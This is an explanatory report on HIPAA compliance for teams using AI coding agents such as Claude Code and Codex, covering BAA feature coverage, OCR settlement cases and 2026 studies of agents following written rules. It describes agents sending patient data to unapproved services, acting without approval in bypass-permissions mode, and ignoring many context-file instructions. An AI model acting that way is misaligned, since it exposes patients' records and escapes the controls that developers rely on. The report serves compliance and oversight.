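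The risky features are those that remain available even though the BAA doesn't cover them. The Claude Code extensions for VS Code and JetBrains, two widely used families of code editor, work as soon as a developer installs them. The BAA doesn't cover these extensions, although the HIPAA configuration applies to their sessions. Connections to local MCP servers, which link the agent to other programs and services, are also on by default and outside the BAA, as are skills and plugins stored on the developer's machine. An administrator can turn off those connections, skills and plugins through centrally managed settings. Connectors to services such as Google Drive, Gmail and GitHub are off until an administrator enables each one, and the BAA doesn't cover them even then.

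Claude Code can export a record of its activity to the company's monitoring tools, which is useful for the audit controls that the Security Rule requires. The BAA doesn't cover the exported data. If the monitoring tool belongs to an outside vendor and the export includes PHI, the company needs another BAA with that vendor.

The covered features include *bypass permissions* mode, which lets Claude Code act without asking the developer to approve each step. In that mode, an agent could read the production database and send the rows to any server that the developer's machine can reach. The BAA would cover the transfer of those rows to Anthropic, but not anything that happened to them afterwards. A tick in the table therefore doesn't mean that a feature is safe. Anthropic says that coverage means only that the BAA applies, and that the customer decides whether to allow the mode.

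Anthropic refers customers to an implementation guide, available on request, rather than the public tables for the definitive list of each feature's status. RapidDev, an app-development agency, also quotes Anthropic as saying that the signed BAA is the "official source of truth". Coverage also depends on when the customer signed. A BAA signed for the API before December 2, 2025 doesn't extend to the Enterprise plan, and Anthropic covers several API features only under a version accepted after April 1, 2026.

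### What OpenAI's agreement covers

OpenAI offers a BAA for ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace", and its API with certain retention settings, among other products. The consumer plans and ChatGPT Business aren't eligible. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, updated in November 2026, lists Codex as covered in the command line, code editor, desktop application and cloud, provided the developer uses an eligible workspace and an administrator has enabled the feature for their role.

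For versions of Codex that run on a developer's computer, the BAA covers PHI that Codex sends to OpenAI for processing. It doesn't cover Codex running on the customer's machine, or any outside service that Codex contacts because of the customer's use or instructions. For example, the BAA applies when Codex opens the appointment log and sends it to OpenAI. But if Codex then runs a command that uploads the log to a file-sharing site, the BAA doesn't cover the upload, and the customer is responsible for the disclosure.

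OpenAI also names features that customers must keep free of PHI. They include Computer History in Codex, an "improved memory" that draws on past chats, and tasks triggered by events in a connected application. OpenAI also excludes network access for code that runs inside a ChatGPT conversation and for cloud sessions of Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. A feature missing from both lists isn't automatically covered.

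OpenAI's BAA covers the personal agent Dots and publishing a website from a workspace to the public internet. A developer could therefore publish tomorrow's appointments with a covered feature, much as a developer could lose them in Anthropic's bypass permissions mode.

OpenAI's documents conflict over Codex in the cloud, where the agent works on OpenAI's servers instead of the developer's computer. The November list includes it, but under the July 9 version of the OpenAI guide, Codex Cloud is not an eligible service and customers may not process PHI with it. The guide is part of the contract, and the November page refers readers to it for details. However, the guide also links to a web page for the current set of ChatGPT features and allows OpenAI to add to that set. OpenAI most likely extended its coverage after July, but a customer shouldn't have to rely on that assumption. It is prudent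 to keep PHI out of Codex in the cloud until OpenAI either confirms in writing that the customer's own BAA includes it or supplies a newer guide.

The table compares the two coding agents as of early December 2026. OpenAI last updated its list in November, and Anthropic's tables are undated.

| Way of using the agent | Claude Code, under Anthropic's BAA | Codex, under OpenAI's BAA |
|---|---|---|
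| Terminal | Covered with the HIPAA configuration or ZDR | Covered from an eligible workspace |
| Desktop application | Covered on the same conditions | Covered from an eligible workspace |
| Code editor extension | Not covered, but available | Covered from an eligible workspace |
| Cloud sessions | Not covered; unavailable under the HIPAA configuration | Covered in the November list; excluded in the July contract guide |
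| Remote control | Not covered; unavailable under the HIPAA configuration | Covered |
| With an API key | Covered only if the API organisation has ZDR | Covered only if the BAA includes the API with an approved retention setting |
| Built-in web search | Covered | Covered for the ChatGPT workspace; the July guide leaves it out of "Codex Local" |
| Connectors and outside services | Not covered | Outside services not covered |

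The editor row is the easiest to get wrong. A developer who has a BAA with each vendor and switches from Codex to Claude Code in VS Code moves from a covered feature to an uncovered one.

Several conditions apply to the API row. OpenAI's "Modified Retention" is a group of four settings, one of which is ZDR. Under another, "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the content in its abuse-monitoring logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires it, so a customer with a BAA can't assume that OpenAI stores nothing. The customer's Modified Retention setting must be active for the organisation and project that the API key belongs to. Unless the customer has signed separate terms, it may use the setting only for input and output that involve PHI. Most of what a coding agent sends is ordinary source code, so a team that wants to do all its work through such a project should get OpenAI's written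 approval.

### When another company stands between the agent and the model

Many companies buy access to models through a cloud provider they already use, often one with which they already have a BAA. Claude Code can run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, but Anthropic's BAA covers none of these. The company has to find the specific model service by name in the cloud provider's own BAA and list of eligible services. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Microsoft and Google both offer BAAs, in Microsoft's case for services within the programme's scope. Aptible, a hosting company, says that customers using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud are likewise covered by their agreement with Microsoft, not one with OpenAI.

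A product's name doesn't reveal who processes the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider processes it for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic processes it for Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud. So "We use Claude on Google" could mean that either Google or Anthropic processes the data.

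Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether its BAA covers Foundry. Its coverage table lists the Claude API in Foundry as covered when the HIPAA configuration is on, but its page on Covered Models states that the BAA doesn't apply to services bought through another cloud provider, and advises customers to ask both companies. The portal's own use of Claude through Foundry might therefore be covered, but Claude Code through Foundry is not covered according to either page.

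Claude Code sessions that go through another cloud provider run without Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, even if that provider's BAA covers the model. Anthropic's restrictions on web fetching, feedback and similar features don't apply automatically, so the company has to find the equivalent settings and apply them itself. The same is true of an *LLM gateway*, a server that sits between developers and one or more models, often to control costs or keep logs. Anthropic doesn't cover Claude Code when it is used through a gateway. An outside company that runs the gateway receives every prompt and needs its own BAA.

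Articles on the web disagree about whether the vendors' agreements cover the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, so a company should get the answer in writing from GitHub or Cursor's maker, for the exact plan and features it uses. IntuitionLabs says Microsoft's BAA programme covers Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, but that doesn't mean it covers GitHub Copilot, a separate product from a company that Microsoft owns. Cursor offers models from several companies. A software company that uses Claude through Cursor can't rely on its own BAA with Anthropic, because the data goes to Cursor's maker first. It would need a BAA with Cursor's maker, which would in turn need one with each company whose models receive PHI.

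### How coverage moved during 2026

OpenAI changed its position on Codex at least twice in eleven months. Its *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), posted on January 8, placed Codex outside the included functions. An administrator could switch it on, but only for work that involved no PHI. OpenAI also warned that Codex could be exposed to malware and data theft on the open internet, and recommended limiting it to internal sources or a list of trusted sites.

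The rule for ordinary Enterprise and education customers was similar. In the version of its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) posted on March 27, OpenAI said that it had not evaluated Codex for HIPAA compliance and that customers could not use it with PHI. That version didn't apply to the Regulated Workspace, so it doesn't show what the rule was there in the spring.

By about June, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Healthcare and Regulated Workspace functionality* listed Codex on the developer's own machine as covered, for data that OpenAI processes. Customers had to ask their account director to enable it. The July 9 guide put that coverage into the contract, kept the same requirement, and expressly excluded the cloud version of Codex. The November list included the cloud version.

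A company that checked in January and banned Codex from handling PHI was right, but by summer its ban was stricter than the contract required. Relying on an outdated approval is more dangerous. In June, OpenAI's list of covered features included "Memory". In November, the list included "shared memory", but "improved memory" was among the features to keep free of PHI. A company that had approved "memory" in June could have enabled "improved memory" in November, believing it had already checked it.

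OpenAI also changed its definition of zero data retention (ZDR). In March, ZDR meant that OpenAI would neither save the customer's content to disk nor retain it. The July definition dropped the words about saving to disk. The change may only have been tidier drafting, but a company that had quoted the March wording in its risk analysis would need to correct that analysis.

According to RapidDev, in August 2026 Anthropic required zero data retention (ZDR) for any use of Claude Code under its business associate agreement (BAA). Anthropic has since added a second way to use Claude Code under the BAA, the HIPAA configuration, which lets customers lawfully use the models that need 30 days of retention.

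### How to scope a BAA

A company can work out what its own BAA covers in five steps.

1. **List the features in use.** The administrator's settings give a partial picture, so the list should also draw on the developers' computers. For each coding agent, it should record where the agent runs, how the developer signs in, which organisation or project pays for the model, and which connectors, plugins and monitoring exports are active. "Claude Code" is too broad an entry. "Claude Code, VS Code extension, Enterprise sign-in, two developers" is specific enough to check.

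2. **Match each feature to the vendor's list.** The signed BAA and any guide that forms part of it come first, and the public help page second. If the documents conflict or don't mention a feature, the company should treat it as uncovered until the vendor answers in writing. Each outside service that a feature contacts needs a separate entry and, if it may receive PHI, a separate BAA. At this point the company should also compare the vendor's terms with the promises it has made to its own customers.

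3. **Switch off the rest.** Some features have an administrator's setting, and for others, such as an editor extension, the company may have to remove the software from its machines. If a feature has to stay for work without PHI, the company needs to keep real records out of the projects where developers use it. Anthropic tells administrators to warn staff about every feature that is available but not covered. A warning is the least a company can do, and it depends on people remembering it.

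4. **Date the record.** It should include a saved copy of each list, the date on the document or the date of download, the date on which the company accepted the BAA, the organisation's identifier and the name of whoever did the check. A link isn't enough, because the vendor can replace the page behind it. OpenAI's web address for its BAA guide contains no date, so a link that someone saved in one month may lead to different terms in the next.

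5. **Re-check.** New features, new models and new versions of the agent should all prompt another look, as should any change in how developers sign in. Given how often the lists changed in 2026, once a month seems reasonable, and comparing a saved copy with the current page takes a few minutes.

For the ten-person company, the first pass might show that eight developers use Claude Code in the terminal under the HIPAA configuration, which the BAA covers. Two prefer the VS Code extension, which the BAA doesn't cover, but they can move to the terminal. One developer has connected the agent to the issue tracker, so the company either signs a BAA with the tracker's provider or removes the connection. Another has been trying Codex on a personal ChatGPT Plus account, which no BAA covers, and has to stop using it with any project that contains real records. The company should also find out whether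 PHI has already gone through that account, because changing the settings doesn't undo an earlier disclosure.

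## What has the regulator penalised when software or vendors changed?

As of early December 2026, OCR does not appear to have announced a case about a coding agent. AI does not appear in any case title in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, the official list of HIPAA settlements and penalties. HHS last reviewed that list in August 2025. Most of the settlements OCR has announced in 2026 followed ransomware attacks, in which intruders lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

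OCR works slowly, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that agents have caused no violations. OCR's most recent settlement, with Lehigh Valley Health Network in October 2026, concerned an attack in February 2023 (Fisher, *Ransomware Fallout*, 2026). If a coding agent exposed patient records this year, a settlement might not appear until about 2030.

For now, the best guide is a set of older cases in which people changed software, servers or vendors. Nearly all ended in a *resolution agreement*, a settlement in which the organisation agrees to take certain steps and report to HHS, generally for three years, and usually pays. If the two sides can't agree, HHS can impose a civil money penalty. In the standard agreement, the organisation doesn't admit liability and HHS doesn't concede that the organisation complied. The agreement binds only the two parties and their successors, so these cases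 show what OCR has objected to but aren't precedents that a court has to follow.

### Changes that exposed records

WellPoint, a large health insurer, kept ePHI in the database behind a web application. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the company, WellPoint lacked adequate technology to verify the identity of people seeking access to that database from October 23, 2009 to March 7, 2010. HHS said the exposure affected 612,402 people, and the data included names, dates of birth, addresses, Social Security numbers, telephone numbers and health information.

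OCR found that WellPoint had not performed an adequate technical evaluation in response to a software upgrade, which OCR called "an operational change affecting the security of ePHI". The evaluation would have established how far the login software's configuration met the Security Rule. OCR's other findings concerned weak authentication, the policies for authorising access and the disclosure itself. WellPoint reported the breach in June 2010 and agreed to pay $1.7 million in July 2013. The agreement has no corrective action plan, the list of monitored repairs that accompanies most later settlements.

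A coding agent could easily repeat this. Suppose it upgrades the login library in the clinic's portal to clear a security warning, and the upgrade switches off the login check. The automated tests still pass if they only sign in as an invented patient and confirm that the right page loads. Catching the fault requires a test that opens the page without signing in. OCR listed WellPoint's missing evaluation separately from the disclosure, so in principle the software company would be at fault for skipping the evaluation even if no stranger ever found the page.

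The only case here that OCR traced to a coding error is Deer Oaks, a provider of psychological and psychiatric care to people in long-term care and assisted living. National Law Review's *OCR Reaches HIPAA Settlement with Behavioral Health Care Provider* (2025) explains that the error, in a pilot version of an online portal, made patients' discharge summaries public, and search engines indexed them. Although it affected only 35 people, OCR opened an investigation in May 2023 after one complaint. Three months later a ransomware attack hit the company, which notified more than 171,000 people, and OCR widened its investigation.

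OCR concluded that Deer Oaks had failed to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis. Deer Oaks paid $225,000 and accepted a two-year corrective action plan. The payment covered both incidents, so it is unclear what the coding error alone would have cost. The case is relevant to teams that use agents to build quick prototypes because the portal was only a pilot, which Deer Oaks had abandoned by the time of the settlement.

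In the case of NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and Columbia University, the change was an attempt to switch off a server. The two institutions shared a network that gave access to the hospital's patient systems. According to JD Supra, a Columbia physician who developed applications for both of them tried to deactivate a personally owned server on that network. In HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the hospital, OCR said an "errantly reconfigured" server had released the ePHI of 6,800 patients to Google and other search engines.

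OCR found that neither institution had a risk analysis covering all the equipment and systems that used ePHI. Columbia's left out the server in question, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university. In 2014 the hospital paid $3.3 million and Columbia $1.5 million. Neither agreement lists a missing evaluation among the violations, but both gave the institution 120 days to develop a process for evaluating environmental and operational changes, and HHS would then review that process. The hospital also had to train its staff to run equipment that reaches its ePHI only under the IT department's management. A coding agent that works under a developer's account can create the same problem, since it may be able to start or stop servers that are missing from the inventory.

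St. Joseph Health installed a new server for patient files and left its file-sharing application on the default settings, which let anyone on the internet open the files, according to JD Supra. Holland & Hart's *Conduct a Thorough HIPAA Risk Analysis or Pay Big Fines* reports that 31,800 patients' files were exposed for a full year. NetSec.News quotes OCR's finding that St. Joseph "failed to conduct an evaluation in response to the environmental and operational changes" from the new server. St. Joseph did have a risk analysis, but contractors had carried it out in a "patchwork fashion". It agreed to pay $2,140,500, according to HHS's *$2.14 million HIPAA settlement underscores importance of managing security risk* (2016).

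Defaults are easy to miss when reviewing an agent's work, because a reviewer normally reads the lines the agent added or changed. If the agent creates a storage folder without specifying who may read it, the dangerous setting is the provider's default, which doesn't appear in those lines.

Cottage Health, a California hospital group, had two exposures that together affected more than 62,500 people. In the first, which it reported in 2013, the Windows settings on a server let people open files of ePHI from the internet without a username or password. In the second, in 2015, IT staff misconfigured a server while responding to a troubleshooting ticket, which exposed names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses and lab results. Troubleshooting is also a large part of what developers ask coding agents to do. OCR cited Cottage for inadequate risk analysis and risk management, for not evaluating operational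 changes, and for having no BAA with a contractor that kept ePHI. Cottage paid $3 million in a settlement that OCR announced in 2019.

Aetna, another insurer, paid $1 million in 2020 over three breaches. Two were mailings that revealed health information through or on the envelope. In the other, web services that displayed plan documents to members let anyone open them without logging in, and search engines indexed the documents, exposing 5,002 people's information. OCR cited Aetna for failing to evaluate operational changes and for having no procedure to verify the identity of people seeking access, as it had with WellPoint seven years earlier.

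Health Fitness Corporation runs wellness programmes for other organisations and is a business associate. From about August 2015, a software misconfiguration on its server let search engines find ePHI, and the company didn't discover this until June 2018. It reported that about 4,304 people were affected. OCR found that the company had not carried out a proper risk analysis until January 2024, more than five years after the discovery. The company paid $227,816 in 2025.

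OCR cited the evaluation standard in the WellPoint, St. Joseph, Cottage and Aetna cases. In the two 2025 settlements, Deer Oaks and Health Fitness, it cited the risk analysis requirement instead. Companies must still evaluate changes, but carefully evaluating each release doesn't replace an overall risk analysis, which OCR now looks for first.

### Patient data at a vendor without a valid agreement

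Staff at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) stored the ePHI of 3,044 people with an internet-based service provider from January 2011 to July 2013, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university. OHSU had no BAA with the provider during that time. OCR treated the storage as an impermissible disclosure under the Privacy Rule and the missing BAA as a separate violation of § 164.308(b).

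OHSU paid $2.7 million in 2016, partly over other problems. OCR had also investigated a laptop theft, and it cited the university for incomplete encryption and for weak procedures on preventing violations and handling security incidents. Staff had used the service even though, as the agreement acknowledges, OHSU had HIPAA policies and procedures. The corrective action plan therefore required training on internet storage services and on which outside companies need a BAA. It also required a plan for managers to check whether staff followed the rules.

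HHS's list includes a 2018 settlement with a Florida physicians' group that, according to the settlement's title, shared PHI with an "unknown vendor". An agent that connects the clinic's portal to an email service without a BAA produces much the same result.

An outdated agreement can also lead to a penalty. Care New England Health System provided IT support and information security to a hospital in its own group, Women & Infants Hospital of Rhode Island, under a BAA from 2005. HHS changed the required contents of BAAs in 2013 and allowed until September 2014 to update existing contracts. The hospital didn't update its agreement until August 2015, after OCR had started investigating the loss of backup tapes that held ultrasound images of about 14,000 people. Care New England paid $400,000 in 2016. A BAA with an AI vendor can go out of date much faster, because these vendors' lists of covered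 features have changed several times within a year, although the problem is usually that a feature isn't covered, not that a legal clause is missing.

The Center for Children's Digestive Health, a small medical practice in Illinois, paid $31,000 in 2017 because it could not produce a signed BAA. It had been sending records to Filefax, a storage company, since 2003, but neither party could find an agreement signed before October 2015. By then, Filefax had received the records of at least 10,728 patients. OCR reached the practice through an investigation of Filefax. A problem at a vendor can therefore bring its customers to OCR's attention, even if an agent chose the vendor and nobody remembers approving it.

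MedEvolve, which sells practice management software, is closer to the ten-person company in our example. In 2018 one of its file-transfer servers was open to the internet and exposed the ePHI of 230,572 people. OCR cited the disclosure and the lack of a risk analysis. It also found that MedEvolve had no BAA with a subcontractor, which was MedEvolve's responsibility rather than its customers'. MedEvolve paid $350,000 in 2023.

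### Deleted records and clients who were never told

The Security Rule protects the integrity and availability of ePHI as well as its confidentiality, so destroying records can violate it. In 2018, an intruder gained access to a database that held the records of 2,903 people and deleted ePHI belonging to USR Holdings, a Florida company. USR paid $337,750 in 2025. Among other failings, OCR cited the company for having no procedures to create and maintain retrievable exact copies of its ePHI. The duty to keep backups applies no matter who deletes the data. If an agent with write access to production runs a faulty migration (a script that changes the structure of a database) and wipes the appointments table, OCR could ask the software company for its backups.

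MMG Fusion, the software company that settled with OCR in March 2026, held data much like that in the appointment reminder example: names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, dates of birth, and appointment dates and times (HHS, 2026). An intruder accessed this data in December 2020, and some PHI later appeared on the dark web. The breach affected about 15 million people. OCR found that MMG had no adequate risk analysis and had never told its covered-entity clients about the breach.

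OCR learned of the incident from a complaint and opened its investigation in March 2023. A business associate must notify its clients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach, because the clients must themselves notify patients and HHS. MMG paid $10,000 and, under its three-year corrective action plan, still has to assess the 2020 attack and, as far as possible, send accurate notices to those clients.

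### Why the payment does not track the harm

The largest exposure in these cases led to the smallest payment. The table leaves out OHSU, Cottage, Aetna and Deer Oaks because their payments each covered two or more separate incidents.

| Case | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia (2014) | 6,800 | $4,800,000 | $706 |
| USR Holdings (2025) | 2,903 | $337,750 | $116 |
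| St. Joseph Health (2016) | 31,800 | $2,140,500 | $67 |
| Health Fitness (2025) | 4,304 | $227,816 | $53 |
| Care New England (2016) | 14,004 | $400,000 | $29 |
| Children's Digestive Health (2017) | 10,728 | $31,000 | $2.89 |
| WellPoint (2013) | 612,402 | $1,700,000 | $2.78 |
| MedEvolve (2023) | 230,572 | $350,000 | $1.52 |
| MMG Fusion (2026) | about 15 million | $10,000 | less than a tenth of a cent |

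HHS stated that it had considered MMG's financial condition, which explains at least part of the amount in the last row. The regulations make this a factor in setting a penalty, along with the number of people affected, the length of the violation, the harm it caused and the organisation's record of compliance. A small software company may therefore pay less, but MMG also took on three years of monitoring and has to tell its clients about a breach that is more than five years old.

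Penalties also fall into tiers, based on what the organisation knew and how quickly it corrected the problem. In 2019 HHS announced that it would apply lower annual caps to the less serious tiers. Before inflation adjustments, the annual cap for identical violations is $25,000 if the organisation could not have known, $100,000 if it had reasonable cause, and $250,000 for willful neglect that it corrected in time. The cap is $1.5 million only for willful neglect that was not corrected in time. The number of patients therefore matters less than how many provisions the organisation violated, for how many years, and how culpably. The tiers apply to penalties that HHS imposes. In a settlement, they only indicate what the organisation might face if it refuses to sign.

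Since 2021 the law has also required HHS to consider *recognised security practices*, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. An organisation that can show it had such practices in place for at least the previous twelve months may get a lower penalty, a lighter settlement or an earlier end to an audit, but not immunity. Rules for coding agents that a company writes in the week after a breach won't qualify.

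Even knowing these factors, outsiders can't work out how OCR reached a particular figure. Lehigh Valley paid OCR $800,000 after attackers posted sensitive clinical photographs of patients online. Fisher, a health care lawyer, thought the amount was relatively light and doubted that anyone outside OCR would fully understand it. The same attack had already cost Lehigh Valley $65 million in a class action settlement with patients, so a company that budgets only for OCR's payment could be leaving out most of the cost.

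### Website tracking technologies

Patient data can also leave through the visitor's browser when a web page loads a script that reports the visit to an analytics or advertising company. OCR addressed these trackers in a December 2022 bulletin, which it revised in March 2024. It considers that trackers on pages behind a login, such as a patient portal, generally have access to PHI. The organisation then needs a BAA with the tracking company or a HIPAA authorisation from each patient. Clicking "accept" on a cookie banner doesn't count as an authorisation.

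OCR also applied HIPAA to some public pages. It said a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) could become PHI when combined with a visit to a page about a particular illness, if the visitor was there about their own care. The American Hospital Association and others sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas vacated that part of the bulletin because the combination doesn't reveal why the person visited the page. HHS appealed in August 2024 and withdrew the appeal within days.

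The 2024 ruling left OCR's position on logged-in pages intact, so it is no defence if an agent adds an analytics script to the page where patients see their appointments. A booking form on a public page is also risky, because the patient types in a name and perhaps a reason for the visit, and the judge dealt only with an IP address combined with a page view. The bulletin is guidance, which OCR can revise or withdraw without the procedure a new regulation needs, so a company should check the current text before relying on it. No title in HHS's list up to August 2025 mentions tracking technology, and it is hard to say how actively OCR would pursue such a case.

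### The risk analysis initiative

OCR has a dedicated enforcement programme for organisations that lack an adequate risk analysis. The Biden administration launched it to reduce breaches tied to weak or missing analyses, according to the compliance company Clearwater, cited in Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses*. The Trump administration has continued it. In 2026 OCR extended it to risk management (Lopez, *OCR Video Explains HIPAA Security Rule Risk Management*, 2026), so a company also has to act on the risks it has identified.

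The latest published count is 14 enforcement actions. HHS announced the fourteenth on June 18, 2026, a $450,000 settlement with the health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware attack that potentially affected 10,023 people. The count understates how often OCR faults a risk analysis. In July, HHS announced a $552,250 settlement with OSF Healthcare that also cited a missing risk analysis, but counted it only among its ransomware actions. OCR also faulted Lehigh Valley's risk analysis in October.

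Enforcement has been uneven. In *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026), McDonald Hopkins counted 16 settlements involving risk analysis failures between January and August 2025, followed by a six-month gap. Fisher wrote in *Record Access Remains an Issue* (August 2026) that OCR's settlements had slowed significantly over the past year and a half.

In its press releases, OCR advises organisations to identify where their ePHI is and how it enters, flows through and leaves their systems. A list of approved data flows does this if someone updates it whenever an agent adds a destination. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the inventory and ePHI map in the pending Security Rule amendments already appear in OCR's guidance and corrective action plans. A company that prepares both now would lose little if HHS never finalised the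 amendments.

### What follows for a team that uses agents

The changes in these cases were mostly ordinary technical work: an upgrade, a server shutdown, a troubleshooting ticket, a pilot. It is therefore safer to choose which changes to check by what they affect than by the size of the project. Before release, a team should evaluate any change to a login, the permissions on stored files, a server's exposure to the internet or the list of outside recipients, whoever wrote the change. The team should keep a dated record of each evaluation, since OCR may ask for it years later.

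Search engines had indexed patient records in the NewYork-Presbyterian, St. Joseph, Aetna, Health Fitness and Deer Oaks cases. A simple test might have caught several of these exposures early. After each deployment, a program outside the company's network requests the portal's pages and files without logging in, and raises an alarm if it receives any. A coding agent can write such a test in minutes, but the test has to cover every server that can reach ePHI, and Columbia's risk analysis had missed the server that exposed the records. The test would not have helped OHSU, whose data went to a vendor through an ordinary working account.

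The software company should be able to produce a signed, current BAA for every vendor whose service receives PHI. Its developers also need a quick way to report that an agent has sent records somewhere they shouldn't have gone, because the company must decide whether it has to notify the clinic. The regulator treated MMG's failure to tell its clients about the break-in as a separate violation.

These cases support only limited conclusions. They are a tiny sample. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* calculates that since January 2024 OCR has announced settlements with, or penalties for, 0.001% of the organisations that HIPAA regulates, though it often investigates without taking such action. The investigations described here began with breach reports and complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often similar changes go wrong unnoticed. The agreements also give few technical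 details. WellPoint's, for instance, doesn't explain what the upgrade did to the login software.

Courts may also read the rules more narrowly than OCR does. A 2018 ruling on HHS's list required MD Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, to pay $4.3 million over lost and stolen devices, but a federal appeals court threw out the penalty in 2021. The court held that a "disclosure" requires an affirmative act and that HHS must show that someone outside the organisation received the information. It also criticised HHS for treating similar organisations differently without a good explanation. The court's reading of "disclosure" might help a company whose agent left open a folder that no outsider read, but it would help much less if the agent wrote code that sent appointments to a messaging company every evening.

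These cases differ most from an AI agent's work in the number of changes. Most of them involved one server or one upgrade that nobody had evaluated. An agent may make fifty changes in a day, and none of the cases shows whether an automated check of each one would satisfy OCR. None of them involves PHI in a prompt, either. OHSU is the closest, but its data stayed with the storage provider for up to two and a half years, while an AI vendor with zero data retention might hold a patient's record for only seconds. It is unknown how seriously OCR would treat such a brief disclosure without a BAA.

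## Do coding agents follow written compliance rules?

Oregon Health & Science University had HIPAA policies, but its staff still stored patient records with a provider that had no BAA. Software companies now write similar policies for coding agents, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often agents follow written rules. The rules they tested were ordinary project conventions, such as how to format a commit, not privacy rules.

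### Instructions and limits

Developers usually put standing rules in the context file, which applies to every session. They can also type a rule into the prompt, but it lasts only for that session. Longer rules are usually in policy documents, such as a HIPAA manual on the company's wiki, and these have no effect unless the agent opens them.

A rule reaches the model as text in the conversation, wherever it comes from. No step in the model's processing checks its next tool call against that rule. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells developers to use a hook to block an action whatever the model decides. A hook is a small program that runs before a tool call and can refuse it.

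Suppose the context file contains the line "Do not open production logs." If an agent overlooks the line and opens the log, it sends the details of forty appointments to the model's host. If the agent's account has no permission to read the log, the same command fails however the model interpreted the line.

### A sample rule for PHI

The software company that builds the clinic's portal might put this in its context file:

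```
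## Patient data
1. Use only the invented patients in tests/patients/ for testing and debugging.
2. Read errors from logs/redacted/, because the other logs contain real patients.
3. Send patient data only to the services listed in compliance/data-flows.md.
4. List every outside service that the change contacts in the pull request.
   Write "none" for a change that contacts none.
5. Stop and ask the developer before adding an outside service or
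   working around a refused connection.
```

(A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into the main code.) Each line needs its own evidence.

| Rule | Evidence that the agent followed it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The session record, which lists the files and database tables the agent read |
| 3 | The services named in the changed code, and the running system's outbound traffic, compared with the approved list |
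| 4 | The list in the pull request, compared with the code |
| 5 | A question in the session record before the new service first appears, and the developer's answer |

Reviewing the finished code doesn't help verify compliance with rules 1 and 2, since an agent can read a real patient's record and leave no trace of it in the program. The agent's own statement that it complied is weak evidence for any of the five rules. Even a session record with no violations may only mean that the agent had no access to patient data during that session.

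A better test is to put invented but realistic patient records in an ordinary log, then give the agent a failing software test that the log would explain. The company repeats the task perhaps twenty times with the rule and twenty times without it. If the agent opens the log equally often in both sets, the rule has no effect.

### Most rules were followed always or never

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compares context files with the code that agents later wrote. The study covers 621 versions of context files from public GitHub projects and 6,541 commits (saved changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 of those projects.

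A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that were explicit and described something an agent could do that would leave evidence in the saved files. A second model wrote checking scripts for each instruction. A script was accepted only if it passed at least two test examples and its results largely matched those of a second, independently generated script. Only 2,053 instructions had both an acceptable script and a commit to which they applied.

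On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but the median was 100%. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to a single commit and could only score 0% or 100%. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% scored 0% or 100%.

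When compliance varies this much from rule to rule, a compliance reviewer who confirms that the tests use invented patients learns almost nothing about whether the agent keeps to the vendor list. If the agent instead broke every rule 40% of the time, checking any two or three of them would soon reveal the problem.

Only 18 security instructions remained at the end of the study. Their mean was 58.6%, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion about security. Voria and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 2,300 context files, which found that only 14.5% covered security.

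The measurements are rough, too. When Voria and colleagues checked 94 of the accepted scripts by hand, only 67 tested what the instruction required. The most common fault made a script too strict, because it treated an example in the instruction as the requirement. Many scripts were also too lenient, because they reported compliance whenever they found no violation, and nobody knows which error is larger. The study also didn't include projects that lacked the instruction for comparison, so an agent gets credit for following a naming convention even if it would have used it anyway.

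Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code's (52.2%) or Codex's (51.2%). The context files for the three products contained different instructions, so this isn't a fair ranking. The gap is still a reason to repeat any test of a PHI rule after switching agents.

### Rules the agent has to look up

A HIPAA manual is too long for a context file, so a company may link to it instead. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested something close to this with a benchmark called SWE-CC. They took 823 mandatory policies from the developer documentation of 12 open-source projects and had a model write a small program to check compliance with each. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. Four models, each run in two agent programs, then attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks.

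In the first version of the test, the prompt gave the web address of the policy documents and told the agent to consult them before starting. Agents tried to fetch a document in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved policy text in 12.6%. The rate of attempts varied widely by model. In the same agent program, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

In the runs that solved the task, an average of 22.6 policies applied and the agents broke 7.7 of them. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, complied with 63.8% of the applicable policies across all its runs. (That is slightly worse than the average for solved runs, probably because the two figures weight the runs differently.)

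In the second version, Dang and colleagues removed the search by putting all of a project's policies into one local file and telling the agent to read it, which it did in 91.6% of runs. The number of broken policies fell from 7.7 to 6.6, so most of the violations remained even with the rules in the model's context. The best model's compliance rose to 71.2%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

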